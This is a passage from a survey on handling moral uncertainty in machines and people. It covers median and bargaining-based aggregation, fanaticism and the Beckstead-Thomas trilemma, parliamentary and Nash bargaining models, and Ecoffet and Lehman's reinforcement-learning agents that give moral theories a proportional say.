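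Any theory with a credence above one half determines the median score of every option, however much is at stake under the other theories. Susan, the doctor with one dose of a drug, can give it all to Anne or split it between Anne and the chimpanzee Charlotte. If only humans count, giving Anne the whole dose scores 50 and splitting it scores 49. If Charlotte counts too, the scores are 50 and 98. When Susan's credence that only humans count is 0.51, the medians are 50 and 49, so she gives Anne the whole dose. She lets Charlotte die to gain one point of welfare for Anne, although she thinks it almost as likely as not that Charlotte matters just as much. The credence-weighted sum would favour splitting the dose by about 73 to 50.

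Szabo and colleagues admit that this may seem a lot to give up to avoid fanaticism, and suggest that trimming with a moderate $k$ is probably the best compromise. But the trimmed mean has the same fault at a higher credence. With $k$ at 0.1, a theory with a credence of 0.9 or more has complete control.

The median also depends on where each specification puts its zero. Suppose three equally likely specifications score two options as follows:

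| Option | Specification 1 | Specification 2 | Specification 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

Option A has the higher median. Adding 4.5 to both of Specification 1's scores raises A to 4.5 and B to 5.5. B still scores one point higher than A under that specification, but the median is now 5 for A and 5.5 for B, so B wins. Under the weighted sum, A and B tie both before and after the change.

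Szabo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all the theories share a zero as well as a unit. The weighted sum needs only the shared unit. A shared zero is a considerable extra assumption, because on one theory zero might mean that nobody dies, and on another that nobody neglects a duty. Range normalisation would supply a zero by setting each specification's worst option to 0, but adding a worse option to the list would move that zero.

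### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas explain why every remedy for extreme stakes is likely to have some uncomfortable result. They turn the argument from small steps, which Wilkinson used to defend fanaticism, into a paradox. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers her a series of exchanges. Each multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability of getting them by only 0.1%. She accepts 50,000 exchanges and dies that night, holding a ticket with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

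A rule for ranking gambles can avoid this result only by treating one of the exchanges as no improvement, or by ranking each ticket above the one before it but not the last above the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a rule timid if it sometimes lets a slight reduction in probability outweigh any increase in the payoff, however large. They call it reckless if it would give up any guaranteed payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. A rule is non-transitive if it ranks A above B and B above C but not A above C.

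Every rule has at least one of these properties. If a rule is not timid, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight reduction in probability. A finite number of slight reductions can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive number. If the rule is also transitive, the final gamble must be better than the original certainty, and the rule is reckless.

The same reasoning applies if credences in specifications replace the probabilities of outcomes. The weighted sum is reckless unless something limits the scores. Choosing whichever option is most likely to be right, the rule in Ursula's example, is non-transitive. Capping, trimming and taking the median are timid. Under the median, for example, an option that scores 1 on specifications with a total credence of 0.501 beats one that scores a trillion on specifications with a total credence of 0.499, if both score 0 on the rest.

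Beckstead and Thomas think timidity leads to implausible advice even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would take someone almost to the upper bound on value. A coin toss will give her those years if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. She could switch to a gamble that gives her 10<sup>80</sup> years on heads and one extra second of misery on tails. If value is bounded, she may have to refuse, because the additional years would add less value than the extra second of misery would take away.

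An upper bound on value doesn't rule out long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia where historians can't quite exclude a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible. If the past was as good as everyone believes, the world's value is already close to the bound, and helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. The utopians may therefore do better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

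Recklessness also has serious problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives a prize of 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who ranks options by expected value would consider it better than every prize it could give. After winning any prize, they would want to exchange it for another such gamble, although the two gambles were equally good beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless rules lead to a similar result, whether or not they use expected values, unless they give up some other very plausible principle. Under weak assumptions, a reckless agent will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff.

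*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) rejects the demand for a perfect rule. It treats decision theory as a tool that people did without for most of history and can set aside when it leads to paradox or bad results. A person can decide case by case when to do this, but a designer who wants a machine to do it has to specify when the machine should depart from the formula and what it should do then. If the formula and its exceptions together still rank every gamble, the trilemma applies to that ranking too.

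### Doubts about the bound

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a bound may not prevent recklessness in someone who is uncertain whether the bound is correct. If she deals with uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory will make her reckless too. Baker finds the same problem whether we bound the moral theories or the method for combining them.

Some theories are unbounded. Total utilitarianism, for example, gives every additional happy life the same value, however many there already are. Monton objects to long-shot bets but still thinks that moral value can't have a bound, because one more orphan's welfare matters just as much as the welfare of those already counted. Philosophers can define a version of utilitarianism in which value levels off, but this adds a theory to the set under consideration without removing the original. The unbounded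 version will outweigh the bounded one in a weighted sum once the stakes are large enough.

A designer can avoid that result by capping all the scores, whichever theory they come from, but she may not be sure that capping is right. In Baker's example of a moderate and a fanatical theory, the two options have totals of about 10 and 15 under the ordinary weighted sum, and 9.97 and 5 after capping. Suppose the designer weights each rule's totals by her credence in that rule and adds them. The uncapped rule then prevails only if her credence in it is at least about one half. If the fanatical theory's highest score were a billion instead of a million, the uncapped totals would be about 10 and 10,005, the capped totals would stay the same, and a credence of 0.05% in the uncapped rule would be enough for it to prevail.

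This calculation treats a point under one rule as equal to a point under the other. Multiplying all the capped totals by 10,000 would leave the capped rule's preferences unchanged but reverse the result. For any fixed exchange rate between the two rules, though, the uncapped rule will still outweigh the capped one if the fanatical theory's scores are large enough.

A better reply is that the calculation uses an uncapped weighted sum to choose between the rules, which assumes much of what is in dispute. If the designer instead followed whichever rule she had more credence in, a small doubt about the cap would have no effect. But she would have to defend that choice too, and could be uncertain about it. Baker mentions that one could end this regress by holding that an agent ought to follow the correct decision theory even if it doubts which one is correct. This is externalism applied to decision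 theory instead of morality, and Baker leaves open whether it can be defended. A machine with a fixed rule would have no such doubts, but its designer would still have to choose the rule.

### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues think domination is a problem under factual uncertainty as well as moral uncertainty. Someone who is unsure about the facts should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, so ordinary decision theory also needs an answer to fanaticism. They concede that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one, but argue that the best solution for factual uncertainty will probably be the best for moral uncertainty too.

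They reject the simple solution of giving extreme theories no credence. If someone had zero credence in an absolute ban on lying, no evidence could change their mind, even if all of their intellectual peers came to accept the ban after long reflection. Even an infinitely small credence seems overconfident to them, because Kant and Anscombe, on some readings, defended absolutism.

Baker doubts that any of decision theory's solutions transfers easily to moral uncertainty. The most promising one under factual uncertainty is a bounded utility function, because a person's utility function is her own and may have limits. Under moral uncertainty, the scores come from the theories, and the person can't be sure that every theory has a bound. Baker thinks nobody can be certain that all rational utilities are bounded, since it seems rational to value each extra happy day as much as the last. This weakens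 the argument that a theory's scores must be bounded because they are just the utilities it tells people to adopt.

Another candidate is philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which adjusts probabilities to reflect a person's attitude to risk. One of her examples squares the probability of doing better than the worst result. A credence of one in 100,000 in a theory that promises something wonderful then counts as only one in 10 billion, but large enough stakes can still make up for that.

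This kind of caution makes domination worse in the robot's case, because risk aversion gives extra weight to bad results and the worst ones come from deontology. With two possible scores, the method takes the lower score and adds the difference between the two, multiplied by the square of the higher score's probability. The left room gets −10,000 + 0.99² × 9,999, or about −200, and the right room gets −1,000 + 0.99² × 998, or about −22. The right room's lead doubles from 89 to 178.

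If the adjustment instead reduces small probabilities to zero, it faces the same objections as ignoring small credences. Baker cites arguments that such rules either let someone lose money through a series of trades or violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. Baker also argues that we can't exclude every extreme theory on the grounds that we know it to be false, because nobody knows this about all of them.

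Not all of these doubts count against borrowing from decision theory. The objections to ignoring small probabilities are equally strong whether the uncertainty is about facts or values, as MacAskill and colleagues would expect. The main difference between the two cases concerns bounds, and it matters less to a designer who can cap every score than to a philosopher who wants to represent each theory faithfully. The designer still has to choose how high to set the cap and where to put zero, and decision theory doesn't settle either choice.

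MacAskill and colleagues also suggest a response that applies only to moral theories. An absolute prohibition might rank options without specifying how much worse one is than another. The robot's deontology would then only rank the right room above the left, and with a credence of 0.01 it would lose to utilitarianism. This response suits theories that don't quantify how much better one option is than another, but in the robot's case, using only a ranking would discard the strength of deontology's obligations.

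Baker ends by considering whether to accept fanaticism. Anyone who did would urgently need to find out which high-stakes theories are most plausible, and would soon move from moral philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism in search of theories with ever larger infinities. Baker sees this as a reason to look more favourably on methods that never calculate an expected value, such as one where delegates for each theory bargain over what to do.

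## Bargaining and parliaments among specifications

A designer who doubts that the specifications share a scale can use bargaining instead of adding up their scores. Each specification gets an imaginary delegate who cares only about what that specification values. The credence in a specification determines its delegate's bargaining power, and the system does whatever the delegates would agree on. Larger scores don't give a delegate more power, but a delegate can protect what its specification values most by conceding on other issues.

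### A parliament of moral theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty in 2006 and published a brief, informal sketch of it in 2009. Each moral theory is represented by delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the theory's probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and a morally uncertain person should do what the parliament decides. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the parliament more definite rules.

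If the option with the most votes won, a theory with a credence of 0.51 would control every decision, and its delegates would have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, where an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority can then gain from a deal with a small minority. But an option that almost nobody supports will occasionally win. Newberry and Ord avoid this by deceiving the delegates. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but it can work here because the delegates are imaginary and know only what the designer stipulates.

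Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 0.1 that the welfare of all animals does, and 0.2 in a rule that forbids eating pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. If she followed the most probable view, she would order the pie. If she chose the option most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which is permissible under two views with a total credence of 0.5. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, because 60 of its 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the linguine and none strongly opposes the curry. Their guess is plausible, but they can't derive it because the example doesn't give the delegates' scores.

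The firefighting robot's parliament would have 99 utilitarian delegates and one deontological delegate. With only two rooms to choose from, they have nothing to trade, so the left room wins by 99 votes to 1. The lone delegate could achieve more if there were a third option. Without a deal, the utilitarian delegates believe there is a 1% chance that the robot will go right, so their expected score is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.01. They would accept any plan that scores even slightly better. For example, the robot might drag the collapsed person a little further from the flames on its way to the left room, if the delay reduced the expected number of lives saved by less than 0.01. The utilitarian delegates would concede no more than this even if deontology's scores were a million times larger.

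Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better than the weighted sum at finding compromises. Suppose two theories score option A at 10 and 1, option B at 1 and 10, and option C at 5 and 5. The weighted sum never chooses C, however the designer weights the theories. But C is also worse on both theories than a coin toss between A and B, which has an expected score of 5.5 on each. Delegates who expected a lottery to decide, and who cared only about expected scores, would agree to a compromise only if every theory scored it at least as high as the lottery, so they would not all agree to C either.

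### The Nash bargaining solution

A parliament leaves the deals themselves to guesswork. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the guesswork with a formula from economics. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what bargainers should agree on, and showed that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- Changing the units or the zero point of one party's scores makes no difference.
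- No available alternative is better for one party without being worse for another.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version that drops the third condition so that credences can differ. The system chooses the option $a$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \big(V_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

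The product sign means multiplying the brackets for all the specifications. The term $d_i$ is the score that specification $i$ gives to the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails, so each bracket is a specification's gain from the agreement. An option is eligible only if every specification scores it at least as high as the disagreement point. The options usually include lotteries, which each specification scores by their expected value.

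The units drop out of this formula. If a designer replaces $V_i$ with $kV_i + c$, the constant $c$ disappears in the subtraction, and the factor $k$ multiplies every option's product by $k^{p_i}$, which can't change their order. Dividing a theory into similar versions makes no difference either, because the exponents of identical versions add up to the original credence. (Nash voting, which Ecoffet and Lehman use in trained agents, is a different method despite its name.)

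The formula gives a very different answer to the problem of dividing 100 units between two projects. Specification A, with a credence of 0.6, values the first project at 1 per unit, and specification B, with a credence of 0.4, values the second at 2 per unit. The weighted sum gives everything to B's project. Suppose that each specification's project gets nothing if the parties disagree. If A's project gets $x$ units, the product is

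$$x^{0.6}\,\big(2(100 - x)\big)^{0.4} = 2^{0.4}\,x^{0.6}\,(100 - x)^{0.4}$$

This is highest when $0.6/x = 0.4/(100 - x)$, which gives $x = 60$, so A's project gets 60 units and B's gets 40. The split would be the same if B valued its project at 2,000 per unit, because only the constant at the front would change. Raising A's credence from 0.66 to 0.67 moves one unit to A's project, whereas under the weighted sum it moves all 100.

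The robot can't divide itself between two rooms, but it can use a lottery. Let $q$ be the probability of going right, and let the disagreement point be the worst outcome for each theory, which is −2 for utilitarianism and −10,000 for deontology. Utilitarianism then gains $1 - q$ and deontology gains $9{,}000q$, so the product is

$$(1 - q)^{0.99}\,(9{,}000q)^{0.01}$$

The product is highest when $q = 0.01$, so the robot goes right with probability 1%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, for any two opposed options with a disagreement point of this kind, each option's probability equals the credence in the theory that favours it. If the robot can't randomise, the formula gives no answer, because each room leaves one theory with no gain and both products are zero.

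### Where the parties stand if they disagree

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there may be a strike, and both sides can estimate what it would cost them. Bargaining among moral theories has no such natural fallback, so the designer has to choose a disagreement point, which is the result assumed if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three main candidates. The first gives each specification the score of its worst available option, even though no single outcome may be that bad for all of them. The second, the random dictator, is a lottery in which each specification's highest-ranked option has a chance equal to the credence in that specification. The third is an outside default, such as doing nothing.

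The first two candidates give the robot the same 1% lottery, but an outside default can change the result a lot. Suppose that doing nothing scores −3 on utilitarianism, because everyone is lost, and −5,500 on deontology, because standing still is less bad on that view than walking past someone in plain danger. Deontology's delegate would then refuse any lottery with less than a 50% chance of the right room, and the formula gives a chance of 51.5%. The delegate does well, even though deontology still has a credence of only 0.01, because it would lose relatively little from disagreement.

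### Options that nobody wants

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme, to ask whether an irrelevant option can affect the bargain. He has four applications and is unsure whether the welfare of all sentient animals counts or only that of humans.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
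| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

The other three applications do at least as well as the rat study on both views, so the rat study is not a serious contender. If the views have equal credence and the disagreement point is each view's worst score among those three, the formula chooses the disease project. Its gains are 5 and 9, while each of the others leaves one view with no gain. If the rat study counts towards the disagreement point, the worst score on the first view falls from 10 to −50. The gains are then 60 and 10 for cash transfers and 65 and 9 for the disease project. The products are 600 and 585, so including an application that Abdullah would never fund changes the choice to cash transfers.

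Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to exclude from the disagreement point any option that every theory ranks below the same alternative. They still regard the two methods as roughly equal in this respect, because a designer who normalises scores could leave out the same options when calculating the variance.

An unwanted option can also let an unlikely specification take control. Suppose again that the robot could open the gas valve, which scores −1,000 on utilitarianism and −11,000 on deontology. If those scores become the disagreement point, the left room offers a gain of 999 for utilitarianism and 1,000 for deontology, and the right room offers 998 and 10,000. Switching from left to right reduces utilitarianism's gain by about 0.1% and multiplies deontology's by ten. Even with an exponent of 0.01, deontology's tenfold increase raises the product by about 2.3%, so the robot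 goes right with certainty.

For two options, where the minority specification has credence $p$, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition for this result is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{s}{g} \times \frac{G}{S}$$

Here $s$ and $S$ are the majority's and minority's stakes, and $g$ and $G$ are what each would gain over the disagreement point from the minority's preferred option. With the valve, the left side is about 0.0101 and the right side is (1/998) × (10,000/9,000), or about 0.0011. Multiplying all of deontology's scores by a million would have no effect, because $G$ and $S$ would grow by the same factor. Deontology gets control because disagreement would be so bad for utilitarianism that the difference between the rooms hardly matters to utilitarianism's delegate.

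Ignoring options that every theory ranks below some other option would restore the 1% lottery. As with normalisation, though, this fails if deontology scores the valve just above the right room. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism better than the weighted sum but is not immune to it. They leave open how often real cases meet the condition.

### One large bargain or many small ones

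The formula has no separate measure of how much a decision matters to each theory, so with two options it can only divide the probability between those options. Stakes affect the result when there are more options or when the parties bargain over several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who faces two independent decisions. She can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

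| Combined choice | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny should toss a fair coin for each, and the expected score is 0 on each theory. If they bargain over both decisions at once, they agree that she should let the two die and spend the money on reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on each theory. Each theory's preferred option is chosen in the decision that matters more on that theory. The weighted sum recommends the same choices whether the decisions are taken separately or together, as long as each theory's scores for one decision don't depend on the other.

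The answer therefore depends on how much the designer includes in a single bargain. The largest bargain would cover every choice the agent will ever make, which is far too complicated to calculate, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that choosing any smaller bargain seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma. If their parliament takes narrow decisions one at a time, its majority preferences can form a cycle, as Ursula's choices did, or it can make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another available series. They suggest using common sense to decide what to put to a vote.

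In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) think there is a principled limit on what a bargain should cover, namely the plans that an agent can decide on at the time. Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily make both of her choices together. They admit that the details depend on what it means to be able to decide on something. On this proposal, giving a machine a better planner could change its choices even if its specifications and credences stayed the same.

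### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains:

$$\sum_i p_i \log\big(V_i(a) - d_i\big)$$

The first few points of gain for a specification therefore count much more than the last few, so the formula divides the 100 units even though both specifications value their projects linearly. But the formula averages each specification's gain over any lottery before taking the logarithm, so a lottery that gives all 100 units to A's project with probability 0.6, and otherwise to B's, ties with the 60–40 split.

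Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious flaw. Many people who are torn between two charities want to divide their money, but few would be just as happy to give it all to one charity chosen by a weighted coin flip. The formula supports the split but doesn't capture the caution that seems to motivate it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that such people may believe each charity has diminishing returns, in which case the weighted sum can also support a split. If returns are linear, they think giving everything to one charity may be right.

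Because of this flaw and the problem of small and large bargains, they tentatively preferred, in their 2019 draft, a weighted sum that normalises each theory's scores by their spread. They thought resistance to fanaticism was the best reason to prefer bargaining instead. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two methods is better.

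### Starting from proportional shares

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that people should split their resources. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. Some large donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, seem to do something similar. The weighted sum would recommend this division only by coincidence.

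Their method treats the theories as traders in a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the credence in that theory, and can spend it alone or make a deal with the others. The disagreement point is the outcome if they all spend their shares separately. Credences affect the bargain only through these shares, so the Nash product has no exponents. If the representatives have nothing to gain from a deal, as in Jane's case, the resources are split in proportion to the credences.

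A deal helps when the representatives would otherwise undo each other's work. Suppose Jane instead divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours a contraception charity. Both theories also see some value in bed nets. If $f$, $c$ and $m$ are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and bed nets, the theories' scores are

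$$10f - 10c + 3m \quad \text{and} \quad -10f + 10c + 3m$$

Giving half to fertility and half to contraception scores 0 on both theories, while giving everything to bed nets scores 3 on both, so the representatives agree on bed nets. Multiplying anti-natalism's scores by ten wouldn't change this agreement, but maximizing the weighted sum would then mean giving everything to contraception.

The deal changes if Jane's credences are unequal. If her credence in utilitarianism is 0.9, separate spending scores 8 on utilitarianism and −8 on anti-natalism. The utilitarian representative would no longer agree to put everything into bed nets, which would score only 3. But the two representatives could agree to spend about 78% on fertility and 22% on bed nets, which raises the scores to about 8.5 and −7.1. Anti-natalism's representative gives up its contraception budget in exchange for more than twice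 that amount going to bed nets.

### Jackson cases

Proportional division can be disastrous when the parts of a divided effort interfere with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues test their method on Jackson cases, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which an agent should choose an option it knows is not the best because every alternative is too reckless. In the standard example, 100 miners are trapped in one of two mineshafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all of them, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither lets 10 drown. The rescuer should block neither, even though one of the other options is certain to be better. Susan's choice to split the drug between Anne and Charlotte has the same structure, except that she is uncertain about morality rather than the facts.

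In Kaczmarek and colleagues' own version, 10 giraffes are trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the rest. Partly blocking both washes debris into the shafts and kills all the animals. If the rescuer blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. The rescuer gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view that all these animals count equally and to a view, based on Shelly Kagan's work, that a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

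| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks evenly would be the worst choice on either view. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore use a lottery instead, in which each representative's chance of deciding equals the credence in its theory. Without a deal, the expected scores are 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is better on both views, so the representatives agree to it. The paper scores that option at 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of survivors, but those scores also beat the lottery. On the scores in the table, blocking neither shaft also has the highest weighted sum, by 13.5 to 12.5. On the paper's scores, blocking the canaries' shaft has the highest weighted sum, by 12.5 to 12.

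Susan's case shows an advantage of bargaining over the weighted median. With a credence of 0.51 that only humans count, the median gives Anne the whole dose for a gain of one point over splitting it. The lottery between Anne and Charlotte has an expected score of 25.5 if only humans count and 74.5 if both patients do. Splitting the dose scores 49 and 98, so both representatives prefer it to the lottery.

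Sometimes the representatives have no deal to make. In another of their examples, someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing a man called George in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it. If the lottery decides, George has a 10% chance of being pushed. One author finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. In their alternative, the representatives negotiate as if the lottery were real, but the person then takes the option with the highest probability.

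Under that alternative, the robot always goes left. If the robot faces the same choice in 1,000 buildings and treats each as a separate bargain, deontology's representative gets nothing in any of them. With a real lottery, the robot would go right about ten times. The designer has to choose between never acting on the minority view and sometimes acting on it when nearly all the credence is against it.

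### Trading over time

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives an earlier and less formal account, which he calls internal bargaining. A person's money and time are divided among imaginary sub-agents, each representing a moral theory, in proportion to her credence in that theory. In one example, a diner has a credence of 0.4 that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 0.6 that it is permissible. Splitting the meal or drawing lots would ignore how much more is at stake on the first view. Plant suggests that the sub-agents would agree on salad, and that the sub-agent who thinks meat is permissible would ask for something later in return, such as more time spent on charity work.

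The sub-agent with the larger share could insist on meat. Plant expects it not to, because it will want the other's cooperation in later decisions, as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have reason to cooperate. He acknowledges that the bargaining is only a metaphor and that adjusting it can produce different outcomes. A person can fill in the details with common sense, but a machine would need exact rules for what one sub-agent owes another and for how long.

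Plant thinks bargaining also explains why fanaticism about values seems worse than fanaticism about facts. He compares two gambles that someone could take instead of saving one life for certain. One has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The other is certain to convert someone to a religion that values the conversion as much as saving a billion lives, but the religion has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Only the second seems to him to be a mistake. Someone who bargains internally can treat the gambles differently because the religion's sub-agent controls only a millionth of their resources.

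This protection depends on classifying the doubt as moral. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but spends nearly all her time and money on helping them because there are about 10<sup>19</sup> of them. If her doubt is about what insects can feel, it is factual. Any theory that values animal welfare will then include that doubt in its own expected scores, and its delegate will spend its whole share on insects. Bargaining doesn't prevent this, because it limits only how much one specification can take from the others.

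Plant also sees a difficulty with learning. He imagines a philanthropist with a credence of 0.4 in a theory that favours AI safety and 0.6 in one that favours reducing poverty, who expects further study to leave her evenly divided. The sub-agent for reducing poverty would oppose the study because it would lose resources. A consistent person can't expect her credences to move in a known direction, but the problem remains if she expects no change on average. If the sub-agents share her forecast and value resources linearly, they expect the same average share whether or not she studies, so none of them has a reason to want her to. If each expects the study to prove it right, they will all favour it, just as Alice and Bob both favoured their bet on the colour of the cake. In both cases, the sub-agents ignore the value of finding out which theory is true. Plant suggests that some sub-agents could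 begin undecided, so they have something to learn.

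## Training agents that give each theory a proportional say

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the first algorithms that let several moral theories share control of an agent over a long series of small actions, and tested them on simulated trolley problems. Bogosian had already argued for morally uncertain machines, but offered no algorithms or experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory to have a proportional say, meaning that its influence depends on its credence and not on the size of the values it assigns.

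### Valuing an action without controlling the next one

Philosophers usually study moral uncertainty using choices among complete options, such as saving the people in one room or the other. A reinforcement learning agent takes smaller actions, such as moving one step to the left, and the value of each depends on what the agent does next. If several theories share control, there is no guarantee that the agent's later actions will be the ones any given theory recommends.

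Ecoffet and Lehman replace the usual reward function with one function per theory. $W_i(s,a,s')$ is the score that theory $i$ gives when action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$. The value of an action under that theory is then

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_i^t\, W_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

This is the expected total score under theory $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows its actual policy, which is a compromise among all the theories rather than the policy that would score best under theory $i$ alone. The discount factor $\gamma_i$ can make later scores count for less, but Ecoffet and Lehman set it to 1 in their experiments.

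Ordinary Q-learning, a standard way to learn such values, would overestimate them here. It updates its estimate for an action as if the agent's next action will be the best one available. When each theory has a separate estimate, each estimate is updated as if its own theory will determine the next action. Researchers call this the illusion of control.

One of the test environments shows the effect. A trolley is heading towards several people, and the agent can stop it by pushing a large man onto the tracks. A guard protects the man, so the agent has to lie to the guard first. Suppose five people are on the tracks, and deontology scores a lie at −0.5 and a push at −4. Utilitarianism counts only the people harmed, so a push improves its score from −5 to −1. Suppose also that the agent has credence 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology and, for simplicity, that the two theories' scores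 share a scale.

With Q-learning, lying scores 4 points above honesty under utilitarianism because the score is calculated as if the agent will then push. After weighting by credence, utilitarianism's 1.6 for lying outweighs deontology's 0.3 for honesty, so the agent lies. At the next step, deontology's 2.4 against pushing outweighs utilitarianism's 1.6 in favour, so the agent doesn't push and the lie saves nobody.

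Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by using SARSA, an older method that learns from the action the agent really takes next. If that action is $a'$, the estimate for theory $i$ moves towards

$$y_i = W_i(s,a,s') + \gamma_i\, Q_i(s',a')$$

Utilitarianism's value for lying now reflects that no push will follow, so the agent stays honest. In the experiments, agents trained with Q-learning often told the useless lie. Agents trained with SARSA rarely did, and those few lies came from small instabilities in training.

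### Equal budgets

Using these values, a designer could train one agent on the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores, but the result would depend on the units. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on a trolley problem with two versions of deontology that had the same preferences but scored flipping the switch at −1 and −10. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, an agent that maximizes the weighted sum flips the switch if the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2 with the first version, or above about 0.71 with the second.

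They treat the problem as an election instead. Each theory gets the same budget of votes and pays the same price for them, and the agent multiplies the votes by the theory's credence. (Theories that do share a scale are first merged into one by the weighted sum.)

In Nash voting, a separate sub-agent votes on behalf of each theory. At every step it casts a positive or negative vote of any size on each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total, and the size of each sub-agent's votes comes out of its budget. A sub-agent that tries to overspend has its votes scaled down to what it can afford, and has nothing left for the rest of the episode. Ecoffet and Lehman give this example in their conference slides:

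| | Theory 1 (0.2) | Theory 2 (0.8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on doing nothing | 1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Vote on flipping the switch | −2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Budget before voting | 3.5 | 2.1 | |
| Budget after voting | 0.5 | 0.6 | |

The agent flips the switch. Theory 1 has lost the vote and has also spent most of its budget.

The sub-agents learn by competing against one another, each trying to maximize its own theory's score. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which no sub-agent could do better by changing only its own voting strategy.

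Multiplying the votes by credences, rather than the budgets, prevents a theory from gaining influence when it is split into identical versions. Suppose votes have a quadratic cost, so that a budget of $b$ gives a vote of $\sqrt{b}$. If the budgets are set by credences of 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism, the theories have votes of 0.63 and 0.77, and utilitarianism wins. But if the designer divides deontology into two versions that agree about this case, each with a credence of 0.2, their combined vote is $2\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.89, and deontology wins. When credences scale the votes instead, two identical theories with half the credence each add up to the original.

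Ecoffet and Lehman also considered using the random dictator lottery to make decisions. They object that a theory with a credence of 0.1% might favour something disastrous according to nearly every other theory, such as shutting down the internet forever. If the agent draws a new theory at every step, this theory has about a 63% chance of being drawn at least once in 1,000 steps. Drawing only once, before deployment, would reduce the risk, but many teams may deploy agents, and each change in credences would seem to require a new draw.

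### Votes that have to match preferences

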